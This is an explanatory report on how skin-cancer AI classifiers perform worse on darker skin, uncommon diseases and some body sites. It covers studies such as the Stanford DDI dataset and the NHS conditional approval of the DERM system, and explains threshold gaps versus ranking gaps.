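# Skin-cancer AI on darker skin and rarer lesions: the performance gaps, and whether they can be fixed without retraining

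## How a skin-lesion classifier decides, and what a subgroup gap is

Skin-lesion classifiers are computer programs that estimate, from a picture, whether a mole or other skin growth is malignant. Much of the research concerns melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. Melanoma makes up only about 1% of skin cancers in the United States but causes a large majority of skin-cancer deaths, according to the American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Melanoma Skin Cancer*. In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 prospective studies with more than 2,500 participants and found that the programs and dermatologists performed comparably on average, though the way the studies selected patients left a high risk of bias.

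A program that performs well on average can still work badly for one group of patients. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging by Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), describes a test on biopsy-confirmed photographs in which accuracy fell on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Researchers disagree about the remedy: some would change the cut-off above which the program calls a lesion suspicious, some would pass risky cases to a clinician, and some would train the model differently. Which of these can work depends on how the errors arise.

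### From photograph to advice

A skin-lesion classifier takes either a clinical photograph, taken with an ordinary camera or phone, or a dermoscopic image. A dermatoscope magnifies the skin under a light that reduces surface reflection, revealing colours and structures that the naked eye misses. The classifier converts the image into a single score, and a higher score means the lesion is more likely to be malignant.

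Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, used a very simple method to build 133 classifiers for chest radiographs, skin lesions and retinal images. They shrank each image and fed it to an encoder, a neural network that other teams had trained on large image collections. The encoder turned the image into several hundred numbers, called features. A logistic regression then multiplied each feature by a weight, added the products and converted the sum into a score. Competition systems are larger. ADAE, which won the 2020 melanoma challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), combines eighteen networks, four of which also use the patient's age and sex, the body site and the image size.

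To turn a score into advice, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the program calls a lesion suspicious. Lotfinia and colleagues chose theirs so that 80% of the malignant images in a validation set (labelled images kept out of the fitting) scored at or above it. They then applied the same threshold to every patient.

A classifier's effect on the patient depends on who receives its output. DermaSensor, which analyses scattered light instead of a photograph, flags lesions for primary care doctors to refer. The review *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* puts its sensitivity at 95.5%, but the device also flags up to four in five benign lesions. In other settings, a dermatologist sees the score and makes the decision. For the PROVE-AI study, *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, Marchetti, Cowen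 and colleagues (2023) showed ADAE's scores to dermatologists at a New York cancer centre and asked what they would do. The dermatologists said they would biopsy 386 of the 410 lesions above the threshold and would not biopsy 151 of the 193 below it.

### Two kinds of error

Every lesion in PROVE-AI was biopsied regardless of its score, so the study provides real counts to illustrate the basic definitions. Of the 603 lesions, 95 were melanomas and 508 were not.

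Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the program calls suspicious. At its threshold, ADAE flagged 92 of the 95 melanomas, a sensitivity of 96.8%. The false positive rate is the share of benign lesions that the program calls suspicious. Here 318 of the 508 other lesions scored above the threshold, a rate of 62.6%. Many papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, or 37.4% in this case. The study counted only melanoma as a hit, so the 318 false positives include 22 other skin cancers.

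Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more harmless moles. Missing a melanoma is the more serious error, because melanoma is highly curable until it spreads. In SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US National Cancer Institute, five-year relative survival is 100% for melanoma confined to its original site, 76% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 34% once it has reached distant parts of the body. A false alarm usually leads to a biopsy, a scar and some worry.

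Doctors can put a number on this preference. Suppose a dermatologist will biopsy any lesion with at least a 5% chance of being melanoma. Among lesions at that cut-off, they biopsy 19 that are not melanoma for each one that is (0.95 divided by 0.05), so they are treating one missed melanoma as equal to 19 unnecessary biopsies. At a 2% cut-off, the ratio is 49 to 1. Marchetti and colleagues took 2% to 20% as the relevant range of cut-offs.

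### Ranking and calibration

Unlike sensitivity and the false positive rate, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Suppose two malignant lesions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The malignant lesion scores higher in five of the six malignant–benign pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In PROVE-AI, ADAE's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.780 for the dermatologists' own estimates before they saw its score.

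Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed frequency. If a program assigns a 20% risk to each of 50 lesions, about ten should turn out to be malignant. If only five do, the program overstates the risk, even if it is generally good at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones.

Ranking can improve while average calibration gets worse. After the PROVE-AI dermatologists saw ADAE's scores, their AUROC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.780 to 0.816. But their average estimate of the chance of melanoma also rose, from 20% to 24%, further above the 16% of lesions that were melanomas.

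Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested ADAE in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*. They fitted extra models to predict where its score and the outcome would disagree, using variables such as age, sex, body site and hospital. On the 2020 challenge images, ADAE was more prone to overstate risk than to understate it, and age was the strongest marker of the errors apart from the score itself. ADAE failed the test, but the test allowed no tolerance, so the failure alone means little and the link with age is the more useful result.

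### Which groups, and what counts as a gap

Studies usually divide patients by skin tone, age or body site, and divide lesions by how rare they are.

Most studies classify skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced it in 1975 to sort people by how their skin reacts to ultraviolet light, from type I, which always burns and does not tan, to type VI, which always tans and seldom burns (Khalkhali, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *MST-AI*). It is therefore only a stand-in for colour. Researchers often merge the six types into pairs. For example, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a Stanford collection of 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, has 208 images of types I–II, 241 of types III–IV and 207 of types V–VI.

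Studies use different age bands. Lotfinia and colleagues divide patients at 40, 60 and 80, while Marchetti and colleagues divide them at 65. Age matters partly because melanoma is unevenly spread across age groups. In the SEER figures, people aged 65 or over account for 57% of new melanomas, and people under 35 for about 4%.

Body site matters because the visual signs differ. Pham and colleagues explain that on palms and soles, pigment along the skin's ridges suggests melanoma, while pigment in the furrows more often means a harmless mole. On the face, hair follicles interrupt the usual pigment pattern, so doctors study the follicle openings instead. Under a nail, they examine the width and colour of lengthwise bands.

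A disease can be rare in the population or scarce in the training images, but only scarcity in the images affects the program. The two often go together, though a fairly common condition will also be scarce in the images if the hospitals that supplied them saw few patients with it. Pham and colleagues note that diagnoses absent from the training images have proved particularly hard for algorithms, and that a program may give a confident answer to an unfamiliar picture when it would be safer to defer to a doctor.

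A subgroup gap is a difference between groups in one of the measures above. Lotfinia and colleagues compute it as the highest group value minus the lowest. This can't be negative, and with a finite number of patients, chance makes it positive even when the program works equally well for everyone. They therefore compare each gap with the gap expected from chance, which they estimate by repeatedly resampling the patients. PROVE-AI shows why this is necessary. ADAE's sensitivity for patients with skin type IV was 100%, but that group had only three melanomas, so a single miss would have cut the figure to 67%. The study had no patients with skin types V or VI.

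### Ranking gaps and threshold gaps

A gap in error rates can come from the ranking or from the threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues separate the two because they call for different responses. An invented example with three groups of patients shows the difference.

In group A, the scores of benign and malignant lesions follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. If one malignant and one benign lesion are chosen at random, the difference between their scores (malignant minus benign) has mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is 0.92. A threshold of 1.16, which is 0.84 below the malignant mean, gives 80% sensitivity and a 12% false-positive rate.

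In group B every score, benign or malignant, is 0.8 lower than in group A, perhaps because the camera or lighting differed. The distance between benign and malignant scores is unchanged, so the AUROC is too. But the malignant mean is now 1.2, barely above the threshold, and sensitivity falls to 52%. In group C the benign scores match those of group A, but the malignant scores average only 1. The benign and malignant scores therefore overlap more, the AUROC is 0.76, and sensitivity at the shared threshold is 44%.

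| Group | Mean score, benign / malignant | AUROC | Sensitivity at 1.16 | False positives at 1.16 | Threshold for 80% sensitivity | False positives there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 2 | 0.92 | 80% | 12% | 1.16 | 12% |
| B | −0.8 / 1.2 | 0.92 | 52% | 2.5% | 0.36 | 12% |
| C | 0 / 1 | 0.76 | 44% | 12% | 0.16 | 44% |

Groups B and C have similar sensitivity but different problems. Group B has a threshold gap, so lowering its threshold to 0.36 makes its error rates match group A's exactly. Group C has a ranking gap. It can also reach 80% sensitivity, but only if the classifier flags 44% of its benign lesions, because the scores of its malignant and benign lesions overlap too much for any threshold to separate them.

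The false positive rate can help identify which kind of gap is present. In group B, it fell from 12% to 2.5% along with sensitivity, as it must when a whole group's scores drop and the threshold stays fixed. In group C, it didn't change. Lotfinia and colleagues warn against judging from false positives alone, since the group with the fewest false alarms may also have the most missed cancers.

A threshold gap is also a calibration failure, because the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. If melanoma is equally common in groups A and B, a lesion that scores 1.16 in group B has about five times the odds of being malignant as a lesion with the same score in group A.

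With real scores, a group can have both problems at once. Two groups with equal AUROC can also differ at the high-sensitivity end of the ROC curve, where cancer screening operates. In that case, moving the threshold closes only part of the gap.

### Post-hoc fixes and retraining

A post-hoc fix changes what people do with a model's output but leaves its trained weights alone. One such fix is to set a different threshold for one subgroup. Recalibration maps the model's scores onto corrected probabilities. Escalation passes a case to a clinician, and routing uses a rule to choose which model or person judges each case.

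Retraining changes the model's weights. Developers can train a new model from scratch with different images or a different objective (the quantity that training minimises, usually the average error over all images), or they can fine-tune the existing model, which means training it further on new images.

Two methods fall between post-hoc fixes and training a new model. Refitting the last layer keeps the encoder frozen and fits only the final weights to new labelled images. The classifiers of Lotfinia and colleagues have this structure, with at most about a thousand fitted weights on top of an encoder that has millions. Refitting can improve the ranking because it reweights the features, but it cannot recover detail that the encoder has discarded. Pruning deletes selected weights or units, such as those that respond most differently to light and dark skin. Both methods change the weights,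 so by the strict definition neither is post-hoc, but they need far fewer labelled images and far less computing than training a new model.

Adjustments that keep a group's scores in the same order do not change that group's AUROC. New thresholds and ordinary recalibration preserve the order, so they can correct the problem in group B but not the one in group C. Escalation is an exception among post-hoc fixes because a clinician can add information that the score lacks. In PROVE-AI, three melanomas scored below ADAE's threshold, and the dermatologists would have biopsied two of them anyway.

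### Melanoma in Black patients

Melanoma is far rarer in Black people than in White people. *Cancer statistics for African American and Black people, 2025* (Saka, Giaquinto and colleagues, 2025) gives US rates for 2017–2021 of 1.1 new cases a year per 100,000 Black men and 38.1 per 100,000 White men. For women, the rates were 0.9 and 25.9. The American Cancer Society puts the lifetime risk at about 1 in 1,000 for Black people, 1 in 200 for Hispanic people and 1 in 33 for White people. These figures are grouped by race, which is only loosely related to skin type.

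Doctors also find melanoma later in Black patients. In US data for 2011–2015, Culp and Lunsford (2019), in *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans*, found that 55% of melanomas in Black patients were still localized at diagnosis, against 78% in White patients, while 16% and 5%, respectively, had spread to distant sites. The gap was similar in 2016–2020, when 16.9% of Black patients and 4.8% of White patients had metastases at diagnosis, according to *Precision Oncology in Melanoma*. Five-year relative survival is 67.6% for Black patients and 93.2% for White patients, according to Okobi, Abreo and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Melanoma Incidence, Prevalence, Stage at Diagnosis, and Survival*. Late diagnosis does not explain the whole survival gap, since Culp and Lunsford found that even among localized cases, survival was 85.8% in Black patients and 97.5% in White patients.

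Black and White patients also tend to get different types of melanoma. Acral lentiginous melanoma, which grows on palms, soles and nail beds, has poorer survival than the most common type in White patients. It made up 46% of the melanomas of specified type in Black patients and 2% in White patients, although its rate was about the same in both, 0.2 per 100,000. Its share is larger in Black patients because they rarely get the types that are common on pale skin. *Primary cutaneous melanoma in Black patients*, an analysis of 2,464 cases, found that 52.8% of the tumours were on the legs or feet.

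An image collection from ordinary clinics will contain few melanomas on dark skin, and many of those will be on the soles or under the nails, where the visual signs are different. A classifier that misses cancers on dark skin may therefore be failing because of the skin tone, the body site, or a tumour type that was rare in its training images.

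## What has been measured on darker skin

Testing whether skin tone itself affects a classifier requires photographs of cancers on dark skin, a biopsy result for each, and similar cases on light skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced DDI, the first public image collection to include biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. The team ran three classifiers on it, and all three ranked lesions less accurately on dark skin than on light skin. The classifiers are now old, but much of the later evidence reuses the photographs or cites the result.

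### How the Stanford team matched the cases

The team began with patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino and had a skin biopsy at a Stanford clinic from 2010 onwards. Staff photograph every lesion they biopsy from about six inches away, usually with a smartphone. Two dermatologists determined each patient's Fitzpatrick type from the visit notes, the photograph of the lesion and a portrait, if there was one.

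For each lesion on type V or VI skin, the team looked for one with the same microscopic diagnosis on type I or II skin. The two patients had to be the same sex, within ten years of each other in age, and diagnosed within the same three-year period, because phone cameras improved over the decade. When no such match existed, the team accepted a similar kind of lesion, such as one non-melanoma skin cancer for another, to preserve the ratio of malignant to benign lesions. This produced 208 lesions on light skin, 49 of them malignant, and 207 on dark skin, 48 of them malignant. The team did not match the 241 photographs of lesions on type III–IV skin, which turned up during the search, so the useful comparison is between types I–II and types V–VI.

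Three other dermatologists rated the quality of the photographs and found no significant difference between the light and dark groups. Rulers and pen marks don't explain the results either. One of the classifiers did worse on photographs with these marks, but they were less common in the dark-skin group.

### Three classifiers and their thresholds

ModelDerm is an online classifier trained mainly on ordinary photographs of white and Asian patients. The Stanford team collected its outputs in December 2020. DeepDerm is the team's reconstruction of a well-known 2017 Stanford model, which learned from both ordinary and dermoscopic images. The team trained the third model on HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 dermoscopic images. Most patients in the training data for DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model were white. The HAM10000 model was also at a disadvantage on every skin tone, because it had learned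 from dermoscopic images and DDI contains none.

For each model, the team kept the threshold that had given the best F1 score on the model's original test images. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged lesions that are malignant). The team did not adjust the thresholds to DDI, because a company selling such a product would also fix its threshold in advance.

Maximising F1 is an odd way to choose a cut-off for cancer. In theory, the threshold that maximises F1 is a risk equal to half the best F1 value, so a model whose best F1 is 0.7 flags only lesions with at least a 35% risk of malignancy. For melanoma, Marchetti and colleagues put the risk thresholds that matter to dermatologists at 2% to 20%. Some of the low sensitivity on DDI therefore comes from the choice of cut-off and would appear on any skin tone.

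The table gives the results for all lesions, and then for common diseases only, with the preprint's specificities converted to false positive rates.

| Model | Lesions | AUROC, I–II / V–VI | Sensitivity, I–II / V–VI | False positive rate, I–II / V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | All | 0.64 / 0.55 | 41% / 12% | 25% / 11% |
| ModelDerm | Common | 0.68 / 0.70 | 45% / 25% | 23% / 12% |
| DeepDerm | All | 0.61 / 0.50 | 69% / 23% | 62% / 32% |
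| DeepDerm | Common | 0.64 / 0.55 | 71% / 31% | 61% / 32% |
| HAM10000 | All | 0.72 / 0.57 | 2% / 6% | 1% / 1% |
| HAM10000 | Common | 0.75 / 0.62 | 2% / 6% | 1% / 1% |

ModelDerm flagged about 20 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of the 48 on dark skin. DeepDerm flagged 34 of the cancers on light skin and 11 of those on dark skin. On dark skin, DeepDerm's AUROC was no better than chance, and it flagged a larger share of benign lesions (32%) than of malignant ones (23%).

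Both models had lower sensitivity and fewer false alarms on dark skin, so their scores there were lower overall, as in group B of the invented example. But their AUROC also fell, which a simple shift in scores would not cause.

Sensitivity alone is a poor guide to a subgroup gap. At its threshold, the HAM10000 model flagged one cancer on light skin and three on dark skin, so a comparison of sensitivities would find no disadvantage for dark skin. But it had the widest AUROC gap of the three models, 0.15, as well as the best overall AUROC.

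All three models did far worse on DDI than on the data their developers used. ModelDerm's AUROC dropped from 0.93 or 0.94 to 0.65, DeepDerm's from 0.88 to 0.56, and the HAM10000 model's from 0.92 to 0.67. Dark skin accounts for only part of this, since even on skin types I–II no model scored above 0.72. Doctors had biopsied every lesion in DDI because it looked suspicious, so the collection lacks the harmless moles that are easy to classify.

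Like the preprint, the version published in *Science Advances* in August 2022 concluded that the models were weak on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. It also found that dermatologists working from the photographs did worse on dark skin, and that fine-tuning on DDI images closed the gap for the two models the team could retrain.

### Skin tone or case mix

The matching was less exact than the plan suggests. Common diseases such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The other 32 on dark skin were uncommon diseases, a category that includes Kaposi sarcoma and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that starts in the skin. At least 25 of the dark-skin cancers must therefore have had a light-skin partner with a different diagnosis. All three models did better once the team removed uncommon diseases, so some of the apparent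 skin-tone gap may be due to the larger share of uncommon diseases among the dark-skin cancers.

The table's rows for common diseases are the fairer comparison, though they include only 16 cancers on dark skin. With only these diseases counted, the AUROC gap hardly changed for DeepDerm (from 0.11 to 0.09) or the HAM10000 model (from 0.15 to 0.13). It disappeared for ModelDerm, but ModelDerm still caught 45% of the common cancers on light skin (about 19 of 42) and 25% of those on dark skin (4 of 16). Equal AUROC with unequal sensitivity is consistent with a threshold gap, though with so few cancers the pattern could easily be luck.

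Daneshjou and colleagues point out that ModelDerm had the most varied training images of the three models. That may be why its gap closed, but one model isn't enough evidence to be sure, especially when outsiders can use it only through a website.

Body site could also explain some of the remaining gap. The team matched on diagnosis, age, sex and date, but not on where the lesion was. It also counted melanoma as a single disease, so a melanoma on the sole of the foot could be matched with one on the back, and Black patients' melanomas are often on the feet. DDI is strong evidence that these three models performed badly on Stanford's dark-skinned patients, but weaker evidence that skin colour was the reason.

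### The pooled estimate

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) is a meta-analysis and the first attempt to produce a single estimate of the gap across many studies. It covers 18 studies from 2020 to 2025, with more than 70,000 test images. Six of the studies contributed results by skin tone. The pooled AUROC was 0.89 for skin types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI, a difference of 0.07 (p < 0.01). The difference between specialist clinics (0.90) and smartphone settings (0.81) was 0.09, so how and where people take the picture may matter at least as much as skin tone.

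The six studies differ widely. One is DDI, another used dermoscopic images from several German hospitals, a third mixed smartphone and clinic photographs, and a fourth tested a combined system of sound and images. Tjiu and Lu also divide light from dark skin differently than DDI does, counting type III as light and type IV as dark. Where a study did not state skin types, they could take them from descriptions such as "Asian" or infer them from the country, treating Taiwan as roughly types III–IV and northern Europe as I–III. Types inferred from the country depend on where the hospital is, so for some studies the skin-tone comparison may partly be a comparison of countries, cameras and clinics.

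The data also contain errors. The table of included studies lists DDI as 1,850 images on which ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.90. DDI has 656 images, ResNet-50 was not among the three models tested, and none of them scored above 0.67. PROVE-AI is listed with an AUROC of 0.89 for a single network, but it tested ADAE, a combination of eighteen networks, which scored 0.857. Elsewhere, the paper lists the largest of the six skin-tone studies as reporting only accuracy, which is not enough to compute a pooled AUROC.

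The direction of the result fits the rest of the evidence, and the DDI error probably doesn't exaggerate the difference, since the gaps in DDI itself ran from 0.09 to 0.15. But the two pooled values, 0.89 and 0.82, are unreliable, so the 0.07 difference is at best a rough estimate. It also measures ranking, not how many more cancers are missed on dark skin, which depends on each program's threshold.

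### Chatbots and foundation models

People can now show a photograph of a mole to a general-purpose chatbot that was not designed to classify skin cancer. In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and has since replaced. They chose 324 DDI photographs from six categories of lesion and asked for three ranked diagnoses for each, labeled benign or malignant.

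The chatbot's first diagnosis was melanoma for 100% of the melanomas on types I–II, 29% of those on types III–IV and 43% of those on types V–VI. The confidence intervals (57–100%, 8–64% and 16–75%) correspond to 5 of 5, 2 of 7 and 3 of 7, a total of only 19 melanomas. The study gives p = 0.038 for the difference between types I–II and types V–VI, using a test that assumes larger samples. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about 0.08. The evidence for a difference between types I–II and types III–IV is stronger, with p about 0.03 on the same test.

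The false alarms are firmer evidence because they involve far more lesions. Specificity for melanoma was significantly lower on types V–VI than on types I–II, and overall accuracy in identifying melanoma was 42% on types V–VI against 71% on types I–II. With so few melanomas in the sample, accuracy this low must come mostly from other lesions that the chatbot misclassified as melanoma. ModelDerm and DeepDerm did the opposite, flagging fewer lesions on dark skin than on light skin, benign and malignant alike. A program can evidently fail on dark skin by flagging too many lesions or too few, and lowering the threshold would increase the false alarms.

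Housley and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone when they looked only at whether the chatbot called a lesion benign or malignant. That is a somewhat different task from naming the diagnosis, since a chatbot can call a lesion malignant but name the wrong cancer. The study is also limited because its images of skin types V–VI included no basal cell carcinomas, a very common skin cancer, and because the chatbot received no information about the patient or the body site. The researchers describe the images as dermoscopic, but DDI consists of ordinary close-up photographs.

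Dermatology now has its own foundation models, large networks that developers train on many kinds of skin image and then adapt to particular tasks. Anriot and colleagues compared one of them, PanDerm, with doctors in a large study published in *JAMA Dermatology*. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that the study tested 652 physicians and several programs using a pool of 1,117 cases, which deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions.

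The version of PanDerm that used only dermoscopic images chose the right one of nine diagnostic categories in 72.2% of cases, compared with 56.7% for an older type of network. Physicians averaged 65.9%, and those with more than ten years' experience reached 74.2%. PanDerm separated benign from malignant lesions with an AUROC of 0.91. LaGrego breaks down the physicians' results by experience but gives no results by skin tone. Average performance has clearly improved since the DDI models, but the average doesn't show which patients benefit. The older models also had AUROCs of around 0.9 on their developers' own data before anyone tested them on DDI.

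### Studies that point the other way

Few researchers check for a gap. Dowie (2025), in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, cites a 2023 systematic review of 232 studies of skin-cancer programs. Only 1.3% of the studies, or about three, described the patients' Fitzpatrick skin types. Dowie also searched for papers comparing light and dark skin and found eight, most of which showed lower accuracy on dark skin.

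The most favourable result comes from Schneider and colleagues (2023), who tested a program by a company called Triage on 163 photographs of skin types IV–VI. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly, but the study differs from DDI in several important ways. It had no light-skin group, so it can't show whether a gap existed. Three-quarters of the photographs showed conditions other than growths, such as rashes and infections. Only 11%, about 18, showed malignant growths, so a program could do well on this test and still miss most melanomas. The study also checked the program's answers against a specialist's diagnosis, whereas DDI used biopsies.

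At the other extreme, Kamulegeya and colleagues (2023) tested a program called Skin Image Search on type VI skin in Uganda. It was correct in 17% of cases, compared with 69.9% for light skin in its training results. That comparison exaggerates any gap because it sets a field test against a developer's figure, and the two cover different images. Accuracy also varied by disease, from 80% for dermatitis to zero for fungal infections. Like the Triage result, this one concerns skin disease in general and provides little evidence about cancer.

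A more careful design holds the number of training images constant, to test whether darker skin is harder to classify even when data are not scarcer. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained one model on light skin (types I–III) and another on darker skin (types IV and V). Dowie reports that each set had 150 images and that accuracy for melanoma was 60% on light skin and 53% on darker skin. The seven-point gap is small compared with DDI's, and with so few images it may be noise. The task was also easier, since the models only had to tell melanoma from basal cell carcinoma. Both are cancers, so the result doesn't show how often either model would mistake a cancer for a benign lesion.

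Benčević and colleagues (2024) found that segmentation, the step in which a program outlines a lesion, was less accurate the darker the skin. They suggest that lesions contrast less with the surrounding skin when it is dark. A classifier need not draw an outline, but it has to find the lesion's edge and colour in the same pixels. If low contrast is the main obstacle, a moderate ranking gap could persist even in a model trained on perfectly balanced images. However, fine-tuning closed the gap for both models in the DDI study, so low contrast didn't make that impossible there.

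### Phone apps

Patients are most exposed to errors when no doctor looks at the result. A team led by Murad Alam at Northwestern University tested ten skin-cancer apps available in April 2026 and published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December. The study used two photographs from each of 193 patients, all of whom had at least one confirmed lesion. According to a Russian news report, *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Gomenyuk, 2026), sensitivity for cancers and precancerous lesions ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%, and specificity from 0% to about 80%. Two apps had a sensitivity of 90% or more, but no app combined high sensitivity with high specificity.

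The apps' sensitivity for melanoma alone ranged from 0% to 100%. The two that detected every melanoma had a specificity of 15% or less, so they cleared at most about one in seven harmless lesions. One app missed all 20 melanomas in the study, according to a dermatologist quoted in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026).

Neither news report gives results by skin tone. The study included only 20 melanomas, so even if a quarter had been on dark skin, each app's sensitivity in that group would rest on five cases, too few for a reliable estimate. The study does show that the apps disagree widely about the same patients. Any claim about how AI performs on dark skin should therefore name the program, because we can infer very little about one app's gap from another's.

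### DERM and the British evidence

The system that works most independently of doctors is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics. It examines dermoscopic images of patients whose family doctor has referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. If DERM judges a lesion benign, the health service can discharge the patient without a dermatologist seeing the image. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that 25 hospital trusts in England already use DERM and that all 18 trusts in the South East region were to start from autumn 2026, extending its coverage by 9 million people.

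Skin Analytics puts the number of patients it has assessed at over 250,000, and the number of cancers found among them at over 25,000. By the company's own monitoring, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. These are averages over all patients, and the 99.5% figure in particular would be a poor guide to performance on dark skin, because it depends heavily on how common cancer is among the patients assessed.

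Where skin cancer is rare, as it is among Black patients, almost any program will have a high rule-out rate, meaning that most of the people it clears don't have cancer. Suppose a program checks 10,000 people, 100 of whom have skin cancer. If it misses half of the cancers and clears 60% of the people without cancer, it sends home 5,940 people without cancer and 50 with it. It is right in 99.2% of the cases it clears, but its sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, is only 50%. Judging whether the program is safe for a group therefore requires its sensitivity in that group and the number of cancers used to calculate it.

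The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments and devices, looked for evidence on darker skin and found very little. Its committee papers, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions selected for referral* (2024), cover DERM and a rival, Moleanalyzer pro, which gives dermoscopic images a risk score. The DERM studies included one with 572 cases and one with 14,500, but most participants were white and very few had skin of types IV–VI. The two main studies of Moleanalyzer pro had 184 and 188 cases, mostly of skin types II–III, and measured accuracy only for melanoma. The outside experts who assessed the evidence for NICE considered it unclear whether either product had been properly validated on darker skin.

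The same experts raised a problem that accuracy figures don't measure. DERM can't assess some lesions, including very large ones, those under tattoos, scars or hair, and those on parts of the body where a dermatoscope doesn't work well. A group with more of these lesions would more often have to wait for an in-person appointment, even if DERM were equally accurate for everyone it did assess.

NICE allowed DERM into use while its maker and the health service collect more evidence, a period that NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives as three years. To reduce the risk of missed or late diagnoses, NICE's *Recommendations* call for a healthcare professional to review the cases of people with black or brown skin. UKAuthority's *AI powered skin cancer detection tool approved for conditional NHS use* attributes this requirement to the more limited evidence for these patients,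 which reflects their lower incidence of skin cancer. NICE made no finding on whether DERM performs worse or equally well on dark skin.

NICE's wording is somewhat unclear about who qualifies for a review. It asks for a healthcare professional, without specifying a dermatologist, to review patients with "black or brown skin", which many people would take to include Fitzpatrick type IV. In *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, Daly, the founder of Skin Analytics, describes the rule as a dermatologist's review for types V and VI. A patient with type IV skin might therefore be reviewed in one hospital and discharged automatically in another. NICE updated its plan for collecting the missing evidence in March 2026 but did not change the recommendations.

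## Gaps by age, body site and rarity of the lesion

NICE's extra review depends on a patient's skin colour, but skin-cancer programs also do worse on uncommon diseases, older patients and some parts of the body. These gaps affect people of every skin tone. They also make the results for dark skin harder to interpret, because darker-skinned patients tend to get different types of skin cancer, on different parts of the body.

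### Uncommon diseases

In Stanford's DDI dataset, a disease counts as uncommon if it has fewer than 1 case per 10,000 people or, where no figure has been published, if three specialists considered it uncommon. Of the 656 photographs, 92 show uncommon diseases. When these were left out, the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.74 for ModelDerm, from 0.56 to 0.64 for DeepDerm and from 0.67 to 0.71 for the HAM10000 model. All three classifiers still scored well below the 0.88 to 0.94 they had achieved on their developers' data, so rarity explains only part of their poor results.

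Including uncommon diseases hurt performance mostly because the models missed a larger share of cancers. Daneshjou and colleagues report that ModelDerm flagged 47% of the 123 common cancers but only 36% of all 171, which implies that it caught about 4 of the 48 uncommon ones. DeepDerm caught about 12 of the 48. Both models' false positive rates were almost the same with and without the uncommon diseases.

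Dermatologists working from the photographs alone did little better. Three of them, deciding by majority vote, caught 88% of the common cancers but only about 13 of the 48 uncommon ones, which include leukaemia in the skin and tumours that have spread there from other organs. Some of these diseases may be hard to recognise in a photograph however many examples a model learns from.

Scarce training images make the problem worse. Training usually minimises the average error, so a disease with few images has little influence on the model. Shah, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *Acral, Head and Neck Melanoma Subtype Classification Performance*, used a public training set of 10,008 images with only 10 melanomas from acral skin (the palms, soles and nail beds). A model that got all ten wrong would lose 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

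The trained model still gives every lesion a score, including lesions unlike anything in its training images. The score does not depend on how many similar lesions were in the training set, so an unfamiliar cancer with the even colour and smooth edge of a mole can get the same very low score as a mole that resembles thousands of training images. Programs that name a disease have a similar weakness because they must choose from a fixed list. HAM10000 covers seven types of lesion and leaves out some that are common on darker skin, according to *Predictive Representativity* (2025). A program that can only choose among those seven will give a wrong name to anything else.

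### Errors that follow the disease

*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and Stanford, tested whether a model's errors depend more on the patient or on the disease. The model ranks 419 skin conditions using up to six photographs and the answers to 25 questions about the patient. Google had trained it on 41,290 cases. The team ran it on 2,250 new cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area and counted an answer as correct if the model's top three diagnoses included the one favoured by a panel of dermatologists.

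The model was correct in 74% of cases with clinicians' photographs and 71% of cases with patients' own photographs, compared with 83% of held-out cases from the same sources as its training data. In a regression that held the other characteristics constant, age, sex, skin type and body site showed no association with the model's errors. Disease category was associated with errors, as were photographs that showed a lot of clothing or background.

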